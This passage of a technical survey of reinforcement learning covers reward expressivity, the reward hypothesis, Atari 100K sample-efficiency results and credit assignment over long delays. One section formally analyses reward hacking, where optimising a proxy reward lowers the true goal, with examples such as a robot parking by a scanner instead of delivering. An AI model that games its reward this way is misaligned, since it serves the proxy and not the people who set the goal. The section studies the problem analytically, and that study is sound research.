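All of this assumes that the original reward describes the task correctly. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, such a reward always exists, because everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that this fails under one natural reading. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One of their definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if these policies all earn the same return and every other policy earns less. No Markov reward can express some tasks of this kind, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may pick any of four directions but must stick to it. A reward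 for going north from a given square cannot depend on which way the agent went before.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose the delivery robot alternates between two floors and can keep left or right on each. Its task is to keep left on one floor and right on the other, and it doesn't matter which is which. Let L₁ and R₁ be what keeping left and keeping right on the first floor add to the return, and let L₂ and R₂ be the same for the second floor. The acceptable policies earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂, and the unacceptable ones earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂. The two acceptable returns add up to the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than each of the unacceptable ones.

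Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The researchers also found an algorithm that constructs a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. However, it needs a complete description of the environment, and a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both.

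One way around this limitation is to record in the robot's state which side it took on the last floor, so that an ordinary reward can favour switching. Another is to use several reward signals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that together they can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues also do not consider how rewards affect learning. The combination lock's all-or-nothing reward expresses its task perfectly, but an agent acting at random needs about a million attempts to receive it.

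### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the question from the other side and asked what a designer's preferences must be like for a reward to express them. The preferences concern histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and lotteries between histories. Four of the conditions come from the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

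- Completeness: the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one option ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it.

These conditions guarantee a utility u for every complete history. A designer could then reward each step by the increase in utility it brings, but working this out may require remembering everything that has happened so far. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same event t before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. Their theorem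 is that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every event t and history h. The discount can vary from one event to another. The theorem also has a formal version in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The two-floor task breaks the fifth condition. The designer wants the agent to keep to the opposite side on the second floor from the one it chose on the first, so the first choice reverses the preference for the second. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or erase a preference, but it cannot reverse one.

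More ordinary goals can also violate these conditions. Suppose a designer wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the average number of collisions stays below a limit. A fast, reckless policy breaks the limit and ranks below a slow, careful one. But if each is mixed half and half with an extremely safe policy, both mixtures may meet the limit, and the one containing the reckless policy then ranks higher because it delivers more. This reversal violates independence. A preference for less variation in the return can instead violate the fifth condition, because the best next action may depend on the rewards the agent has received so far. Adding past rewards to the state solves that problem.

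How much the theorem supports the hypothesis depends on whether its conditions are reasonable demands on a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to reject goals that are incomparable or have no common measure, because the conditions exclude them. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. To write its reward, a designer has to decide how much delay to accept to avoid a given increase in the risk of a crash. The theorem guarantees that a reward exists once the designer has consistent answers to all such questions, but most designers will not have them.

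### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In practice, designers write down a proxy and hope that improving it also improves what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal account of when this can go wrong. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

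J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom but leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room.

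This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. On average, this is worth 1.5 to the owner and 0.5 under the proxy. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 under both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though it is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same is true in every finite environment. If a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies, it must either give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits them, so it is linear in these visit counts. If each policy is a point on a map, with its visit counts as coordinates, a reward is a uniform slope across the map. The stochastic policies fill a whole region, and two slopes that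 face even slightly different ways will rank some pair of points in that region in opposite orders. Potential-based shaping produces an unhackable proxy because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Looking only at policies that score close to the best under the proxy does not help, because these also fill a region. But for any finite set of policies in which at least two differ in their visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, though a designer may not find it useful.

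Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and even if training would never produce either policy. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, although the robot is unlikely to find a solution while learning to wash dishes. The theorem therefore shows that almost no proxy is safe against every possible change of policy, but not how often training will find a harmful change.

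*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what worries designers. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. A delivery robot that parks beside the scanner and delivers nothing would count, but one that takes a few shortcuts and still delivers more parcels than the base policy would not.

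*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a positive result under this definition. It describes a way to correct a proxy and proves that the optimal policy for the corrected reward does at least as well as the base policy on the true reward. The guarantee applies to that optimal policy, so a partly trained agent may still do worse than the base policy.

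## Game benchmarks: how much practice agents need compared with people

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, are the most common test of sample efficiency in deep reinforcement learning. The games range from table tennis to mazes, but an agent can play all of them with the pixels on the screen as input and the same set of joystick actions. Researchers can give an agent as much practice as they want in a simulator.

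### How the scores work

Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalized score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

As in the Rainbow results, random play scores 0 and human-level play scores 1, or 100%. The human score usually comes from a professional games tester at DeepMind, the company that developed DQN. According to *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017), the tester practised each game for two hours, and the researchers then averaged the scores from the next 20 episodes that lasted more than five minutes.

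In Breakout, random play averages 1.7 points and the human tester averaged 30.5. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports 370.6 points for its agent, BBF, a human-normalized score of 12.8. In Private Eye, where the tester averaged 69,571 points, BBF got 40.5, barely more than random play. The mean of the two normalized scores is 6.4, which hides the failure in Private Eye. The median isn't inflated by one very high score, but it depends on only the one or two games in the middle. Many papers therefore report the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average score of the middle half of runs when the runs from all games are ranked together.

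### From 200 million frames to two hours

DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play. In the following years, researchers often raised scores by training agents on more frames. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) found that in about five years the longest training runs grew to 90 billion frames per game, or nearly 48 years of play.

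In 2020 Kaiser and colleagues introduced Atari 100K, a test with the opposite aim. It gives an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Agents usually repeat each action for four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, per game. That is 1/500 of DQN's training and about as much practice as the human tester had.

Dorner also estimated how fast the need for practice was falling, using published training curves to see how many frames each new agent took to match DQN's median score. The lowest number of frames halved about every 11 months. When other early agents' scores were the target, the estimates ranged from 10 to 18 months. Some of this progress came from researchers paying attention to the problem. Retuning Rainbow for small amounts of data, mainly by updating its network more often, improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold. Dorner warned that gains from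 tuning would probably run out. If the trend for one simulated walking task had continued, an agent would have needed only a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

The estimate held up well until at least May 2023, when BBF roughly matched DQN with a 500th of the data, 99 months after DQN's publication. The data needed had therefore halved about nine times, or once every 11 months. The comparison is loose, because Schwarzer and colleagues used the interquartile mean over 55 games instead of the median over 57. If the trend had continued, an agent would match DQN after about eight minutes of play by late 2026. Agents in the Atari 100K papers of 2026 still train for the full two hours, so their results don't show whether this has happened.

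### How BBF works

BBF builds on DQN and Rainbow and, like them, learns Q-values from stored transitions. It learns more from them by training a larger network much more often. DQN updated its network once every four decisions, while BBF makes eight updates per decision, or 800,000 in two hours of play.

Neither change works well alone. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of SR-SPR, BBF's immediate predecessor, its performance collapsed. Frequent updates can make a network fit its earliest experience so closely that it has trouble learning from later experience. BBF therefore partly erases its network every 40,000 updates, or about every five and a half minutes of play. It keeps the stored transitions, so the network can relearn from everything the agent has seen.

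The table lists BBF's main components and what happened when the researchers removed or changed them.

| Component | What BBF does | Effect of removing or changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | Uses 15 layers at four times their usual width, in place of DQN's small network | Narrower versions did increasingly worse, and doubling the width again brought little gain |
| Frequent updates | Makes eight updates per decision | Scores fell with fewer updates |
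| Periodic resets | Restarts the final layers at random and moves the image-processing layers halfway to random values | Scores fell clearly without resets, and also with SR-SPR's gentler ones |
| Shrinking update horizon | Counts 10 real rewards in each target after a reset, falling to 3 over 10,000 updates | A fixed 3 or a fixed 10 gave a much weaker agent |
| Rising discount factor | Raises γ from 0.97 to 0.997 over the same period | A fixed value did worse |
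| Weight decay | Pulls the network's weights towards zero to limit overfitting | Scores fell significantly, and more so with frequent updates |
| Self-prediction | Trains the network to predict its own internal description of later screens | Scores fell substantially |
| Target network | Uses a slowly changing copy of the network in the learning targets | Scores fell sharply with the larger network |

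After each reset, the network starts with a long update horizon, which speeds up learning, and a lower discount factor, which focuses it on rewards within about 33 steps. The update horizon then shortens, which makes learning slower but eventually more accurate, while the discount factor rises to extend the range to about 333 steps. Self-prediction also helps, because it gives the network something to learn from on every screen, even when the agent has earned no reward.

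The researchers developed BBF on the 26 games of Atari 100K, so they repeated many of these tests on 29 other Atari games. Each component they tested helped there too, generally by more than on the original games. This is good evidence that the design works beyond the games it was tuned on.

BBF's interquartile mean (IQM) on Atari 100K was 1.045, where 1 is human level, but BBF beat the human score in only 12 of the 26 games. Its median was 0.917 and its mean was 2.247. The IQM exceeded 1 because high scores in games such as Kangaroo (2.2) offset low scores in games such as Gopher (0.5). The IQM also leaves out the lowest quarter of runs, which includes the worst failures, such as those in Private Eye.

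### Practising in a world model

EfficientZero had already reached an IQM of 1.020 in 2021 with a learned world model. The model predicts the results of an action as a compact internal description of the game rather than as screen images. Before each move, the agent uses the model to search through possible sequences of actions and picks a promising one. EfficientZero V2 extends the approach to continuous actions, such as the forces on a simulated robot's joints.

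DreamerV3 learns a world model from real play that predicts the next internal state, the reward and whether the episode will end. It trains its policy entirely on sequences the model generates, and returns to the real game to collect more data. DreamerV3 was the first agent to find a diamond in the building game Minecraft without human demonstrations or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks, although this took far more than two hours of play. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds from recordings of people playing and from practice inside its world model, with no trial and error in the game itself.

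In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that world models trained to reproduce whole images focus too much on irrelevant detail. They trained two existing world models to also predict which parts of the screen would change noticeably. This raised the interquartile mean (IQM) score of DreamerV3 from 0.521 to 0.593 and that of Simulus, a stronger agent, from 0.913 to 1.004.

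The improved DreamerV3 still scored zero in Freeway, where the player earns a point for getting a chicken across a busy road. Random play also scores zero. This suggests that the agent never found the reward in the real game. If so, its model could not have learned to predict that reward in simulated play.

### Results in 2026

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest IQM of the 2026 papers discussed here. It identifies a feedback loop in Q-learning. When an action earns a reward, the network also raises its estimate for repeating that action on the next screen, because the two screens look alike. The learning target then includes this inflated estimate, which pushes the original one up further. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate could climb as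 high as 100. The paper's agent breaks the loop by ruling out an immediate repeat of the rewarded action when it computes the target. It also averages several networks and resets layers in which a few weights have grown unusually large.

| Agent | Year | World model? | IQM | Games above human score (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow retuned for little data | 2019 | No | 0.183 | 2 |
| SPR | 2021 | No | 0.337 | 6 |
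| EfficientZero | 2021 | Yes, with search | 1.020 | 14 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Yes | 0.521 | 10 |
| BBF | 2023 | No | 1.045 | 12 |
| Simulus with change prediction | 2026 | Yes | 1.004 | 12 |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | 2026 | No | 1.070 | 14 |

The best scores have hardly changed since 2021. The lead of 0.025 over BBF is too small to mean much, because papers can report different scores for the same agent. Chen and colleagues list an IQM of 0.490 for DreamerV3, Peng and colleagues give 0.521, and Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) give 0.54 in *NASDAQ*.

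Some recent work has aims other than a higher score. Liu and colleagues built an agent that reaches 0.42 with a network one-fortieth the size of DreamerV3's. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110.4% of human level with a single model for all the games, whereas most agents train a new network for each game. This figure is probably a mean and so not comparable with the IQMs above. The same paper gives 114.2% for an agent called STORM, which is closer to STORM's mean of 127% in Chen and colleagues' comparison than to its IQM of 64%.

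### Computation in place of practice

These agents need less practice largely because they do more computation per minute of play. DQN trained on 39 days of play in 9.5 days, about four times faster than real time. BBF takes about 10 hours on half of a modern data-centre GPU to learn from 111 minutes of play, more than five times slower than real time. EfficientZero took 8.5 hours with four GPUs and about 512 processor cores.

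Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, measured the benefit of further computation. Their agent, MeanQ-BBF, trains five BBF networks and averages their Q-values, which reduces noise in the learning targets. They compared it with ordinary BBF and with a single BBF network widened to about the same total size as the five, using two updates per decision for all three agents.

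| Agent | Parameters | Computation relative to BBF | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 1 | 0.84 |
| Widened BBF | 210 million | 14.03 | 0.72 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 8.11 | 0.96 |

MeanQ-BBF beat BBF in 15 of the 26 games, while the widened network used the most computation and did worst. Extra computation therefore helps only if the algorithm can use it. Adding updates may be a more efficient use of computation than adding networks, although this comparison relies on results from separate papers. Schwarzer and colleagues' BBF scored 1.045 with eight updates per decision, which takes roughly four times the computation of two. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect MeanQ-BBF to benefit from more updates too, but lacked the computing power to test this.

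For a robot, using more computation to reduce practice is often worthwhile, because computing time costs less than wear, supervision and accidents. But the two hours cover only the final training run. Dorner points out that such figures omit the practice researchers use while developing an agent. Testing one variant of BBF with 15 runs on each of the 26 games takes about 720 hours of play. An engineer without a good simulator would have to collect that experience on real machines.

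### What the 26 games leave out

Feigenbaum and colleagues note that the 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory. The other Atari games are harder, and both BBF and DQN scored significantly lower on them.

The best-known omission is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid enemies and collect keys before opening doors. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) reports that DQN never scored above zero in this game during training, because random actions almost never lead to a reward.

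A method called RND gets around this by giving the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. It scored about 11,000 points, roughly enough to finish the first level and more than twice an amateur's score. But according to Catacora Ocana and colleagues, RND performs poorly in sparse-reward games where irrelevant things move in the background or the agent has to retrace its steps.

Go-Explore, by Ecoffet and colleagues, scored around 40,000 points without prior knowledge of the game, compared with the human record of 1.3 million. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and how it got to them, then repeatedly returns to one and explores from there, so it does not have to rediscover the route by chance. It shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats matching images as the same place. The delivery robot used much the same strategy to solve its combination lock in 42 attempts.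 The basic version of Go-Explore returns to a place by loading a saved state of the simulator, which is impossible in a real building.

### Why people learn the games faster

People often need much less practice than the human tester's two hours. Tsividis and colleagues asked volunteers to play one of four unfamiliar Atari games for 15 minutes, telling them only which keys to use. In three of the games, including Frostbite, players reached the tester's score within that time. BBF reached only 54% of human level in Frostbite after 111 minutes. The comparison with the tester slightly favors the volunteers because it uses each player's best score so far but the tester's average score.

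People might need less practice than agents because they learn faster from the same experience, or because they know more before they start. To find out how much this prior knowledge matters, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game similar to Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then disguised different parts of the game without changing its rules or layout. A new group of 120 people played each main version without being told the goal.

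| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden among identical decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
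| All of this visual knowledge masked | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went for the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Hiding which things were objects slowed players down even more than hiding what the objects were. Players seem to investigate anything that stands out, which leaves them fewer places to explore.

When Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds, fish and other animals in Frostbite, by contrast, first-episode scores did not change significantly, averaging 417 points with blurring and 356 without. The two results can be reconciled, because the blurred animals still stood out as objects and the ice floes and igloo remained recognisable. Knowing about real birds is also little help in a game where birds push the player around, whereas knowing that keys open doors reveals most of the solution to Dubey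 and colleagues' game.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning agent that receives a bonus for curiosity, using a smaller game because their main one was too hard for it. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when new textures hid what objects were and what they were for. The agent took about 4 million actions in both versions. In further versions, it needed more actions only when similar objects no longer looked alike, probably because its image-processing network is built to treat matching patterns the same way.

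Masking all the visual knowledge made people take 11 times as long to finish the main game. If the same factor applied to the smaller game, they would need about 33,000 actions, still less than a hundredth of what the agent needed. This comparison is rough because the agent dates from 2017 and is much less efficient than BBF, and because many people gave up on the fully masked game. Those who finished still knew that things fall down, that the arrow keys move the character and that games have goals. Prior knowledge therefore accounts for a large part of the human advantage, but the experiments cannot show how much of the rest comes from faster learning.

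Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much in total as the human players.

Usually, though, relevant knowledge reduces the practice people need, and it can do the same for agents. People who read the Frostbite manual before playing averaged 1,848 points in their first episode, about five times as many as those who did not. In 2020, Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human score in all 57 games, but it needed 80 billion frames to do so in Skiing. The technology news site The Decoder reports that researchers later cut this to 13 million frames with an agent that used the game's manual. Training language models on vast amounts of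 text before reinforcement learning takes this approach much further.

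## Controlled experiments on long delays between action and reward

A low game score can have several causes. An agent that fails at Private Eye may never have found a reward, or it may have found one and failed to connect it with what it did a minute earlier. To measure the effect of delay separately, researchers build small tasks in which they can lengthen the delay without changing anything else. They also train agents on recorded data that already contains useful behaviour, which removes the need to explore.

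### Noise from the rest of the episode

In a policy gradient, everything else that happens during the episode obscures the effect of one action. Suppose the delivery robot works a shift of T steps and chooses between two lifts at the start. The better lift raises the return by Δ on average. Each step also adds a random amount to the return, with variance σ², because of events such as a blocked corridor or an absent recipient. If these amounts are independent, their variances add, so the return has a variance of about Tσ².

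The robot sees only the return, so it has to compare the average return after each lift. If it takes each lift in half of n episodes, the difference between the two averages has variance

Tσ²/(n/2) + Tσ²/(n/2) = 4Tσ²/n.

A common rule is to trust a difference once it is twice its standard error. Setting Δ = 2√(4Tσ²/n) gives

n = 16Tσ²/Δ².

The factor of 16 depends on how sure the designer wants to be. Whatever level they choose, the number of episodes needed is proportional to the horizon times the noise variance, divided by the square of the effect.

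For a shift of 1,000 steps with σ and Δ both equal to 1, the robot needs 16,000 episodes, or 16 million steps, to learn which lift is better. With only one step's noise added to the lift's effect, it would need 16 episodes. A baseline cannot remove the noise from an event such as a recipient being out six hours later, because it removes only the part of the return that the robot could have predicted before choosing a lift.

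This is consistent with the theorems in which the horizon makes no difference. Those theorems cap the total reward of an episode at 1, so its variance is at most 1/4 however long the episode lasts. In the robot's shift, both the rewards and the noise keep adding up.

### Errors passed back along the chain

One-step temporal-difference learning avoids most of this noise, because its target contains only one real reward. The rest of the target is another estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose that the network's value for each state misses its target by ε. The error at step t is then

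eₜ = ε + γeₜ₊₁ = ε + γε + γ²ε + …

Without discounting, an error of ε per step adds up to Tε at a distance of T steps from the end. If each step adds an overestimate of 0.1, the value 1,000 steps before the end is 100 too high. Errors with random signs would partly cancel, leaving a typical total error of about 3. But Q-learning builds its targets from the highest of several estimates, which is often an overestimate, so the errors tend to have the same sign.

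A target with n real rewards shortens the chain to T/n links and reduces the accumulated error to about Tε/n, but each target then contains the noise of n rewards instead of one.

Learning through a long chain is also slow. In the earlier robot example, the depot's value reaches only 1/65,536 of its correct value on the sixteenth delivery and half of it on the thirty-first. The number of updates needed to correct the value grows in proportion to the delay in this example. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) states that the number grows exponentially with the delay, so its claim does not hold in every setting.

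### What discounting does to a late reward

Discounting limits both problems by shrinking distant noise and keeping the accumulated error below ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for a discount factor of 0.99. But it also shrinks the distant reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7% of its weight, so a reward of 100 at that distance counts for less than an immediate reward of 1. With 0.997, the value BBF works up to after each reset, the distant reward keeps 22% of its weight.

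When the reward that matters comes late, discounting hurts a policy gradient because it shrinks the effect on that reward more than it shrinks the noise. Suppose all 500 steps are equally noisy. A discount factor of 0.99 cuts the noise variance to a tenth but cuts the square of the effect to about 1/23,000, so the agent needs more than 2,000 times as many episodes to detect the effect as it would without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.997, it needs about six times as many.

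### One-step and 64-step learning on a lock

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether errors accumulate in this way. They used a combination lock, a task in which the right action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and rewards are not discounted. In the worst case, the lock is so hard because the agent has to search for the right sequence. These agents did not have to search, because they learned from recorded data that covered all the states evenly. They only had to learn which of two actions was right in each state.

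The researchers compared ordinary one-step DQN with a version that uses 64-step targets, on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. In the longest lock, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,096 estimates with one-step targets and about 64 with 64-step targets.

As the locks grew, one-step learning lost performance faster than the other version. The two versions' Q-values had similar errors relative to the training targets, but one-step learning had much larger errors relative to the correct values, which are easy to calculate for a lock. These larger errors grew with the distance from the goal. The derivation predicts this pattern. An engineer who monitors only the training error could therefore miss the problem.

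Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower-changing target networks helped little or not at all. Park and colleagues could not rule out that a much larger network would eventually succeed, but 64-step learning did far better even with the default network.

The test's data favored 64-step learning because they consisted of runs of 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones. In ordinary recordings, a good action is often followed by several poor ones, whose results lower the multi-step target for the good action.

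### A billion recorded transitions

The same researchers then asked whether enough data could overcome a long horizon in more realistic tasks. They chose four difficult simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, it solves "Lights Out" puzzles with 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. The agents had to reach given goals, and they learned offline, which means from a fixed set of recordings without any practice of their own.

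The largest datasets held a billion transitions per task, about 1,000 times the usual size. To avoid other difficulties, the researchers gave the agents exact positions instead of images and removed goals that might require skills absent from the data.

The experiments tested four standard methods. Flow BC imitates the recorded actions. IQL and SAC+BC use temporal-difference learning and stay close to the recorded actions. CRL learns to distinguish states that followed an action from random states, and uses this to estimate values without temporal-difference learning.

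The other methods in the table shorten the horizon. The n-step version of SAC+BC uses 25 or 50 real steps per target. The hierarchical methods split the policy into one part that chooses a subgoal and another that chooses actions to reach it. SHARSA, which the researchers designed, combines both ideas. It generates 32 possible subgoals, picks the one with the highest multi-step value, and imitates recorded actions to get there. Double SHARSA also selects the individual actions by value. The table gives success rates with 100 million transitions.

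| Method | Horizon it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| IQL | None | 0% | 20% | 13% | 17% |
| CRL | None | 0% | 15% | 2% | 76% |
| SAC+BC | None | 0% | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| n-step SAC+BC | Value | 0% | 71% | 21% | 91% |
| Hierarchical flow BC | Policy | 26% | 6% | 4% | 27% |
| HIQL (hierarchical IQL) | Policy | 8% | 9% | 9% | 76% |
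| SHARSA | Both | 36% | 96% | 64% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA | Both | 22% | 94% | 72% | 68% |

Ten times as much data barely helped the standard methods. With a billion transitions, all four still scored 0% on the cubes, and none got above 19% on either puzzle. Park and colleagues also trained SAC+BC with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, which took eight days. This helped somewhat on some tasks and sometimes hurt performance, but it did not come close to solving them all. The other changes they tried, including transformers, larger batches and five times as much training, also fell far short of that, although several helped in the maze.

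The standard methods generally improved with more data on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, so a fault in the code or the recordings is unlikely. This does not prove that the horizon was the cause, because eight cubes also allow far more arrangements than two. The lock is better evidence of the horizon's effect, since its difficulty comes almost entirely from its length.

Multi-step targets nearly quadrupled SAC+BC's score on the 20-button puzzle, with the same network and otherwise the same training. They did not help on the cubes, where hierarchical imitation, which has no value function, reached 26%. Accumulated value errors therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues argue that long horizons also make the policy itself hard to learn, because the right next movement depends on a distant goal in a much more complicated way than on a nearby subgoal.

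No method mastered all four tasks. SHARSA's score on the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew to a billion transitions, and every method failed on the same one of the five test goals in the 24-button puzzle. Two levels of hierarchy also reduce the accumulation of errors but don't eliminate it, and much of it would return in a task ten times as long.

### What a short window can hide

Shortening the horizon can also remove the information an agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) proves this with three small tasks, for learners that use only segments of H steps.

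In the first, the agent chooses left or right and then follows the same corridor either way. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. If the learner sees only segments from the corridor that leave out the first choice, they look identical for both policies, so no amount of data can show which is better.

At every step of the second task, the agent chooses between a greedy action worth 1 and a patient action worth 0. Taking the greedy action even once leads to a penalty at the end, just beyond the window. With a window of 10 and a penalty of 100, the greedy policy collects 11 before the penalty and ends with −89, while the patient policy ends with 0. A learner that maximises the reward within the window will choose the greedy policy.

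In the third, the two choices lead to different corridors, but the learner's state representation does not distinguish the corridors until the window closes.

Nidadala and Guthi count multi-step returns and hierarchy among the methods at risk, but the proof is narrower than that claim. The multi-step targets in Park and colleagues' experiments include a value estimate for the state reached at the end of the window. This estimate can reflect a later penalty, provided that the state records the greedy action and the data include the end of the episode. The theorem applies fully to learners that ignore everything beyond the window or have no record of the decisive choice. Cutting a day of the robot's recordings into one-minute clips does no harm if each clip shows which floor the robot is on, but it ruins learning if the floors look alike and the lift ride is in another clip.

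### Eligibility traces

An older remedy keeps the one-step errors but uses each one to update earlier states too. The agent gives every state it visits an eligibility trace, a number that is multiplied by γλ at each step. When a prediction is wrong, the agent corrects the value estimates of all recent states in proportion to their traces. With λ = 0 this is one-step temporal-difference learning, and with λ = 1 it amounts to waiting for the actual return.

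The method assumes that recent actions deserve more credit than earlier ones. At the common setting of λ = 0.9, even without discounting, a state 20 steps back receives 12% of the correction and a state 100 steps back receives about 0.003%. This works well when a robot bumps into a wall it has just turned towards, but badly for the choice of lift, where the decisive action came first and the following turns were routine. Raising λ gives earlier states more of the correction but also makes the correction noisier.

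### Moving the reward to the action that earned it

RUDDER tries to remove the delay. It trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to predict at every step an episode's final return from what has happened so far. The reward for each step is then the change in this prediction.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for a delivery and succeeds half the time, depending only on which lift it takes. Before it chooses, the predicted return is 0.5. Entering the correct lift raises the prediction to 1, so the robot immediately receives 0.5. Entering the wrong one lowers the prediction to 0, so it receives −0.5. Later turns don't change the prediction, so the robot receives no reward for them. If the predictions are perfect, the expected future reward is always zero, and the robot can judge an action by averaging its immediate reward.

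This resembles potential-based shaping with the predicted return as the potential. But RUDDER learns its predictions directly from finished episodes, so errors do not pass along a chain of estimates. It adds a correction at the end of each episode so that the new rewards add up to the real return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this keeps the best policies the same even when the predictions are poor.

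They tested RUDDER on three small tasks:

- In a grid world, the agent could defuse a bomb, which earned 1,000 at the end half the time, or collect small immediate rewards for running away.
- In a branching tree, only the first choice was the agent's, and random later events added noise to the return.
- In a 20-step task, two correct opening moves cost 50 at first and earned 150 at the end, while any other opening earned 50 at once.

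RUDDER learned fastest in all three tasks, and its lead over eligibility traces with λ = 0.9 appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. It beat learning from actual returns in the first two tasks. In the third, it also beat reward shaping with potentials that the researchers derived from RUDDER's own rewards. However, the researchers designed each task to expose a weakness of a rival method, so the results show that these weaknesses exist but not how common they are.

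The results on 52 Atari games are more modest. Adding RUDDER to PPO gave higher final scores in 29 games and lower ones in 23, a split that chance could easily produce. The researchers report considerable gains in four games they selected because the rewards are delayed. In one of these, Bowling, RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball.

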